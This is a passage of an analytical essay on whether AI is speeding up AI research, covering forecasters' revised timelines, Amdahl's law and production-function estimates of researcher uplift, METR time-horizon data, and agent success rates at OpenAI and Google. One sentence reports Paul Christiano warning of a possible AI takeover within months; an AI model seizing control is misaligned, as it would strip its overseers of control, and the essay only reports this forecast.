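The AI Futures Project made the largest documented changes to its forecasts after METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly that a lab would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slowed down. Lifland's forecast moved at least two years earlier, since in August his median for automating coding, an easier milestone, had been January 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

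Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and most of the dates fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. One method extended the recent rise in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Others extended staff reports of uplift or Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running their full model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for November. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date was later.

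These results are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic. The group's methods had also agreed with each other in August, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Three months later, an outcome that had less than a 4% chance under its most aggressive model seemed to have occurred.

When a model gives an event such a low chance and a report then finds that it happened, either the model or the report could be wrong. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should then raise their estimate only to 20% (2.4% ÷ 12%). The group raised its estimate much further, so it must have put a lot of trust in METR's finding or little in its own model. Its members called their analysis of what had gone wrong highly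 preliminary, and said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

Other people's changes are harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. According to Mother Jones, he saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. He didn't put a number on that chance, so nobody will be able to say later how accurate his forecast was.

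Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance, and thinks many of those who changed their forecasts a lot were catching up with what the labs had been saying for months. He has a point, because in April the AI Futures Project had noted that some lab researchers it respected expected automated research sooner than the project did, and were saying so in private as well as in public. The project gave their views only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later. Those insiders now look right, at least in thinking that the project's forecast was too late.

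Most people who worry about AI takeover still think it is more likely a few years away than a few months away, according to Mother Jones. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

### How much a short record can show

A single result would do little to settle whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is the better forecaster. Suppose a listener considers them equally good judges today, and takes Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 as exactly 50%, against Erdil's 20%. If none happens by then, the listener should think it 62% likely that Erdil is the better forecaster (80 ÷ (80 + 50)). If one does, the listener should think it 71% likely that Kokotajlo is (50 ÷ (50 + 20)).

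In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz uses the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. By the same reasoning, if 2027 passes without a takeoff, the people who now expect one that year should lose some credibility, and those who claimed to be nearly certain of it should lose more.

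The lab leaders' records are even shorter, with one forecast each in the table from Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg. Even five forecasts would be weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin gets at least four out of five yes-or-no questions right about 19% of the time. The three leaders' forecasts also aren't independent tests. They all depend on how quickly AI learned to write code and carry out long tasks, so a single surprise there could make all three men look like good forecasters or bad ones.

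A short record is more useful for learning how someone forecasts. It shows whether they give dates and numbers, whether they admit misses, and whether their errors lean one way. Amodei's forecast about code was too early, so a listener might reasonably expect the next date he gives for something similar to be too early as well. That correction would not work well for his claims about how fast research is speeding up, where the outsiders' recent errors went the other way.

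The next scores will mean more if people fix the criteria in advance. OpenAI could say now which research projects its AI researcher must complete by March 2028, how often it must succeed, and how much human help it may have. It could also ask someone outside the company to judge the result.

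## Convert faster tasks into faster progress

Even if Anthropic's staff were right in October 2026 that AI made them 12 times as productive, the company's progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because progress doesn't depend only on how quickly people work.

### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a research team spends 40% of its time writing code, and AI makes coding 10 times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 4 hours for the code and 60 for everything else, so the team works 1.56 times as fast.

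This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split part of a program between several processors. To get the new total time, take the share of the work that stays as slow as before, and add the share that gets faster divided by its speed-up. The overall speed-up is one divided by that total. If p is the share that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets:

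overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

For the team above, this is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56. If AI wrote the code instantly, the result would be only 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6).

The calculation has to use the share of time the task took before AI arrived. If a team spends 40% of its time on coding now, with AI making that coding 10 times faster, the same work would have taken 4.6 times as long without AI (0.6 + 0.4 × 10). That is a much larger speedup than a 40% share before AI would give, but it is right only if the team would have written all of today's programs by hand.

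Measurements of single tasks need the same care. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long seven METR staff would have needed, without Claude Code, for the tasks they did with it in January. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but they apply only to those tasks. If such tasks had made up 40% of someone's work before AI, doing them 13 times as fast would make that person 1.59 times as fast overall.

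### Computing power as a second input

Amdahl's law covers people's work, but research also needs chips to run experiments on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a production function, which is an economist's formula for calculating output from the amount of each input. The inputs are labour, whether human or AI, and experiment compute. The output is the total research effort that goes into finding better algorithms.

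The simplest version is called Cobb-Douglas. It raises each input to a power equal to its weight and multiplies the results. With L for labour, K for compute and γ for the weight of compute:

research effort = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

If labour and chips each have a weight of a half, 12 times the labour with the same chips gives √12, or about 3.5, times the research effort. Here, 12 times the labour means that AI is as useful as if every researcher did 12 hours of work in each hour, which is similar to how Redwood Research interpreted Anthropic's earlier figure of 4.

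The result depends heavily on the weights. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested 0.55 for labour, in which case 12 times the labour would give 3.9 times the research effort. If labour's weight were a third, it would give only 2.3 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's weight. Anthropic spends more on compute than on everything else combined, which would suggest a weight below a half for labour. But some of that compute serves customers, so its spending isn't enough to determine the weights.

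Cobb-Douglas also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips, although each further doubling of labour has to replace more and more compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. It is roughly the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute became 10% cheaper relative to labour, a lab with a σ of 0.5 would use about 5% more compute per researcher, and a lab with a σ of 2 would use about 20% more. In Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so having plenty of one is of limited use without the other.

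The general formula raises each input to a power that depends on the elasticity, takes the weighted average, and then reverses the power:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1. With equal weights on chips and labour, 12 times the labour then gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), or 1.85 times the research effort. A million times the labour would still give slightly less than 2 times, because more labour doesn't reduce the first 0.5, which comes from the chips.

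### Nobody knows the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these changes imply an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour could easily replace compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, 12 times the labour would produce 5.3 times the research effort.

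They then measured compute by how many tests a lab can afford to run on models nearly as large as the best one. This measure is the relevant one if ideas have to be tested at that scale, and each test gets more expensive as models grow. The estimated elasticity on this measure was about zero. Twelve times the labour would then add nothing unless the lab could also run more tests.

The same history therefore supports answers from 1 to 5.3, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs.

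The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and took some of the wages from job advertisements. They assumed that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. If that ratio changed much over the decade, the estimate of zero could be badly wrong.

### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

In July 2026, Kwa applied the same formulas to a researcher's working day, with code as one input and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, as the other. He assumed that coding took up half of the day before AI. He was quite unsure of this figure, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed that AI gave no help with the other half.

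Under Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's uplift is the factor by which their code output grew, raised to the power of coding's share of the day. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per person, so with coding at half the day, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. If coding had taken up 30% of the day, it would be 1.87.

Kwa then varied the elasticity, which here measures how well code can replace other work, and found that it made little difference:

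| Elasticity between code and other work | How many times faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because Kwa started from how much code people produced, not how fast they produced it. If extra code is of little use, researchers spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. That speed leaves them a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend most of their day on it, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same eightfold rise.

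The calculation also shows why Amdahl's law is probably too pessimistic here. The law assumes a project needs a fixed amount of code. If research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their code, however fast the AI was. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase, so its staff must have been using more code for each piece of other work.

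But the close agreement between the rows is partly luck, as Kwa points out. The effects nearly cancel when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. Anthropic's prospectus later reported 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. In Kwa's formulas, 45 gives an uplift of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 with an elasticity of 1, and 12 with an elasticity of 2. (The lowest uplift would require coding to be about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe.) The newer figure therefore constrains the uplift less than the older one.

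### Objections to the calculation

The main objection is that a line of code may be worth less now, because AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers whose code METR could compare wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa took a middle value of 1.83, which reduced the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with important code than with minor scripts, he estimated an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

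He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the spring. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so the switch from human code to wordier AI code can't account for most of the later rise. But he concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

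Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running agents and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one check. One colleague thought AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and that about half of it might have very little value. Adjusting for both would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6.

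Readers who commented on the calculation also objected that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which bring in revenue but don't directly improve the next model. Code is also easy to count, so staff may produce more of it than research needs. Kwa infers that the code must be valuable from the time people spend on it, but someone who doubts its value could instead conclude that people are spending their time badly.

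One commenter suggested a test in which an AI deletes as many lines as it can from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the programs do. If the AI samples shrink much more than the human samples, the eightfold figure needs a large correction. Anthropic could run this test on its own code in an afternoon.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5. I put more weight on the objections about value than he does, because evidence from other companies shows that a lot of extra code can fail to produce results.

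### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case inside one company. It tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told his engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check.

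By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but other things at the company had changed too. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, they linked AI to 1.46 times as many pull requests, which is their preferred estimate. Some other methods gave a smaller effect, and the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending.

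The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers came under pressure because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over much of the checking.

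The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. That rate wouldn't show slower damage, such as code that nobody understands. The study also didn't measure what the extra code achieved.

AI developers may be heading the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Over time, human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether people or AI wrote it. They also reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others. The gap was typically 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

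Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to software that people can install. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. For those who had adopted every kind of AI tool up to autonomous agents, the gains shrank at nearly every step:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
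|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Even the extra releases may have had little effect. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. The apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them.

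Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If these two inputs have equal weights, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

That is hard to reconcile with Kwa's calculation, in which an elasticity this low would require coding at Anthropic to have become more than 100 times as fast. The two can differ because Demirer and colleagues hold people's effort at later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move their time to where it is most useful. A lab also doesn't need to find users for a program that runs an experiment, but it still has to find out whether the experiment worked, and more code doesn't by itself speed up that step.

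### What the sums leave out

**Better experiments.** The formulas treat AI as extra labour and the chips as fixed. But AI might also help a lab choose experiments, and Whitfill and Wu note that designing and selecting them carefully can replace some of the compute. If better choices doubled what a lab learns from each chip, 12 times the labour would raise research effort by a factor of 4.9 under Cobb-Douglas, and 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5. This is the most important omission because better experiments raise the limit set by the chips, which faster coding can't do.

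AI agents need compute too. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs AI models as a separate input from the compute for experiments, and either could run short. If agents used a fifth of the chips that previously ran experiments, the 3.5 would fall to 3.1 and the 1.85 to 1.5.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that AI also changes what work a company does. METR's survey found a larger uplift in speed than in value. This suggests that much of the extra work is worth less than the old work, so the speed uplift is too high a starting point for calculating how much faster progress becomes.

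**Duplicated effort.** Making every researcher 12 times as fast is better than hiring 12 times as many, because people in a larger group will often try the same ideas or wait for each other's results. Running thousands of agents at once is partly like speeding up researchers and partly like hiring more of them, so a lab that does this could gain less than a count of agent hours suggests.

### From research to progress

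Faster research speeds up improvements in algorithms but not the growth in training compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the two contribute equally to overall progress. So if algorithms improve R times as fast and compute grows as before, overall progress is (1 + R) ÷ 2 times as fast.

An uplift of 12 then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.2 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.4 with an elasticity of 0.5. METR's estimate of about 2 falls within that range, so it is consistent with the staff polls even if they were accurate for the whole company.

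Kwa guessed that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 3.5, using Greenblatt's weights, but that uplift would only double research. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling progress requires research to go three times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 7.4 with the same weights and 9 with equal ones. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could never make progress more than 1.5 times as fast. If AI really has doubled progress at Anthropic, then either labour substitutes for compute fairly well there or AI is also helping the company get more out of its chips.

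The table applies this calculation to several stated uplifts. The lower figure in each range assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and the higher one Cobb-Douglas, both with equal weights and the same chips as before. The true value could fall outside the range, especially if AI improves the choice of experiments. The ranges also assume that each uplift holds for the whole lab and that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort. The second assumption overstates progress if good ideas are getting harder to find. Whether a speed-up would then lead to further speed-ups is a separate question.

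| Stated uplift | Whose figure | Research speed-up | Progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | Kwa, July 2026 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 6 | Anthropic staff, mid-2026 | 1.7 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 1.8 to 3.5 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

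## Compare the claim with tests of what AI systems can do

If AI is speeding up AI research, the resulting models should be improving faster. Outsiders can look for this by testing released models, and OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI agents succeed at real work inside the companies. These tests are most useful for judging claims about what AI can do. Claims about faster progress are harder to check, because someone has to run the same test on several generations of models and compare the pace of improvement before and after the claimed speedup.

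### METR's time horizons

METR estimates time horizons by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, with success falling from nearly certain on very short tasks to very unlikely on very long ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 software and research tasks. The table shows three of those estimates and a later one reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

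| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high.

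Since 2019, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days. Since 2024, it has doubled every 89 days, 2.2 times as fast. This acceleration is poor evidence that AI's help with research caused it, because the faster trend began in 2024, and even at the start of 2025 Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The current set, which is partly new, makes progress look more than a fifth faster for largely the same models.

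The estimates are least certain for the best models. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few tasks were left to show where its ability ended. The interval for its estimate, 5 to 66 hours, covers about eleven months of progress at the pace since 2024, so a change of pace over one spring could easily go unnoticed. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR later called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

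A single test result can be hard to interpret. In the spring, Todd estimated from Anthropic's own index that Claude Mythos Preview should have an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, shows 4 hours. That is still a big jump from the roughly one hour of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Todd thought such a jump would be better explained by chance, catching up with rivals or an unusually large training run than by AI's help with research.

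The trend is sturdier than the horizons themselves. METR bases a task's difficulty on the average time of the people who completed it, and treats that time as exact. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change too. (AI wrote practically all the code for this reanalysis.)

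The tasks are still unrealistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the 50% success rate is too low to show that a system is reliable. How much this matters depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of a researcher's four-hour tasks, and the researcher redoes the failures by hand. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average task takes 2 hours 15 minutes of the researcher's time (0.25 + 0.5 × 4). If checking takes 2 hours 30 minutes, the average rises to 4 hours 30 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. A longer 50% horizon is therefore evidence of uplift mainly for work that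 people can check quickly.

### The November update

On 20 November, METR published new measurements of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment than on coding. In one task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

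In another task, closer to AI research, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. But METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Either the bar was somewhat lower than real usefulness, or Newsroom America's summary is harsher than METR's own view.

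This result matters most for forecasts of AI research done without people, such as Clark's. A system that builds its own successor has to decide what to measure and notice when a measurement is misleading, and designing an evaluation takes both skills. Models in late 2026 seem near the minimum standard for this, after a clear improvement in one year. But two grades on a rough scale don't give a rate of progress, so they can't show whether judgment is improving faster than before.

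More capable models are harder to measure partly because testing them costs more. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its 2025 trial, paying three people to attempt one 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and some of them might fail. Tasks that require judgment also need human graders, who may disagree. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

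### The steady trend of public models

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks. The best score on the index rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024.

If public models had improved at double that earlier pace throughout those thirteen months, the best score would have reached about 180. The index is therefore evidence against any claim that the industry's public models have improved twice as fast since mid-2025. It is a much weaker test of Amodei's claim that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. If the pace had doubled in July, the best score would have been only two or three points higher by early September, and much of the training for the models released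 by then took place earlier.

One lab can also speed up without changing the pace of the best public score. Suppose the best score rises from 150 to 165 in a year, while a lab that had fallen behind goes from 142 to 165. The lab has gained 23 points while the best score has gained 15, but the lab has only caught up. Naam thinks catching up accounts for much of the acceleration that outsiders can see at Anthropic.

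Mythos Preview may be an example. Outsiders estimated that its score on Epoch AI's index was about on trend, but on Anthropic's own index it looked like six months of progress in two. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, and that one just converted them to Epoch AI's scale to include other companies' models. If so, the contrast can't be due to a different mix of tasks, but it can be due to Anthropic catching up with other companies.

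The overall score can also hide differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, though there was too little early data to be confident. The faster trend since 2024 may therefore not extend to the parts of research where nobody can quickly check an answer.

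The uneven size of a point is a problem for any index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI has equal units, and this matters for measuring speed. Naam notes that among the models METR tested, about five points on Epoch AI's index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At a steady 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Steady growth on the index would then be exponential growth in the horizon, so the straight line on Epoch AI's index doesn't show that AI's usefulness to researchers is growing steadily.

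### Agents on open research problems

Finding a way to improve a system is a harder test than finishing a task someone has already specified. METR ran this harder test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and allowed each up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

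METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. It then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

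These gains were small but not very expensive. At METR's rate, a 1.5% improvement would cost about $3,750 in human work. Even if Opus 4.8 used its whole $10,000 budget, it cost about 2.7 times as much as people would have, which is within the factor of five that Anthropic's policy counts as competitive. This doesn't show that the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, because the policy is about all of their work and the speedrun is one narrow contest with an automatic score. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could go into the project in principle, but he found many of them unoriginal.

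Such results depend heavily on the starting point. Comparing the 1.5% with the 42.87% cut that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra requires knowing how much room for improvement people had left in OpenAI's version.

### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

Researchers at a lab give agents messier jobs than those in benchmarks. In its November report, OpenAI estimates how often agents completed such jobs without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for jobs that would take four to eight hours.

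Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. On their own, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks in launching them, and 25% of tasks in writing code for the software that runs finished models. Even at a leading lab, agents usually needed help with some kinds of coding, so it would be a mistake to treat coding as a solved problem.

These rates are relevant to OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, which covers tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few days. If success keeps falling with task length as it does between the two published ranges, agents would finish a 16-hour task alone about one time in five, and a person would need to step in on the rest. This doesn't refute the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction.

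OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with the agents are worth ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7. That is far below the uplift of 12 from Anthropic's staff polls and close to Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.6. But the question was hypothetical, and reluctance to give up colleagues may have lowered the answers. If respondents imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, the total uplift from agents would also be higher.

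### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam uses these data, and a similar chart that Google published with its model Gemini Argon, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward to account for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one, and he says the gap is growing.

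OpenAI's own numbers offer a rough check. Suppose success follows the kind of curve METR uses, and that each published rate applies at the middle of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours when the middle is a geometric mean. The two rates for each month are then enough to calculate both horizons:

| OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
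| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At an 80% success rate, the October figure matches Naam's, though the exact agreement is partly luck because he used more detailed data and an adjustment. Growth at 80% is also slow, as he says. At 50%, however, the horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the four months implied by the index. The same records can therefore support the claim that AI is improving nearly as fast as the benchmarks suggest or the claim that it is barely improving, depending on the success rate someone chooses.

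The 80% figure is the less certain of the two, because it lies far outside the ranges used in the calculation. It is also very sensitive to the share of tasks that no agent could complete. If 15% of requests are impossible or too unclear to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.94 × 0.85). If 20% are, it has to succeed at all the others. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such cases, but the result depends on how many there are.

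Some of the gap also comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as five hours could take a lab's own researcher half an hour. A full tenfold difference would reduce gaps of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

Closing even the full 33-fold gap would take only about five doublings. If real-task horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark horizons in twenty months. At OpenAI's recent 50% pace, they would take about two years. If the 80% horizon continued to grow as slowly as it has since March, closing the gap would take more than seven years. So a large gap doesn't rule out automated research, but it makes forecasts for early 2027 harder to believe.

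The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. As agents improve, people may give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold the rate down even as ability rises. People may also learn to avoid the tasks that agents tend to fail, which would push the rate up. OpenAI could measure the effect of these choices by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

Naam is right that labs should publish data from real work, and that a 30-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a lab can hand over a working week. His evidence is less persuasive against the claim that progress is speeding up. An agent that needs frequent help can still make a researcher faster, and neither company's success rates measure how quickly its models are improving overall.

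### Errors in both directions

Tests that are scored automatically tend to overstate what AI can do. Labs train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Most benchmarks measure the same skills that this training develops. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index behind its estimate for Anthropic may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of easily verified tasks.

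Outside tests can also make AI look weaker than it is inside a lab. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, may add them some time after release, and skips some. Labs also spend more on running their agents. METR capped each speedrun attempt at $10,000, but in October an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile was running agents that would cost a customer $23,000 a day. This spending could explain some of the difference between public tests and insiders' accounts.

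These errors affect estimates of AI systems' ability more than estimates of how fast it is improving. If labs always release models four months after training them, the public trend is four months late but just as steep. It would be too shallow only if the delay grew. So if Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled by October 2026, its public models should start to show the faster pace in the first half of 2027, unless the company keeps its best models internal for longer than before.

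## Read an audit from inside a lab

Public tests can't settle whether a lab's research has sped up, so METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking at records that outsiders never see. The best-known result of its 5 November 2026 assessment is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. That result combines a measurement with several judgments about causes and the coming year. Readers can partly check the measurement but have to take most of the judgments on trust.

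### What METR could see

METR's staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the models were improving faster, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether something would soon hold progress back.

METR's text, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, explains why the team hadn't expected a clear acceleration. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow very fast for the pace to double.

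thezvi reprints METR's summary of the data it received. The table sorts most of it by the question it helps to answer.

| Question | Data METR saw | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
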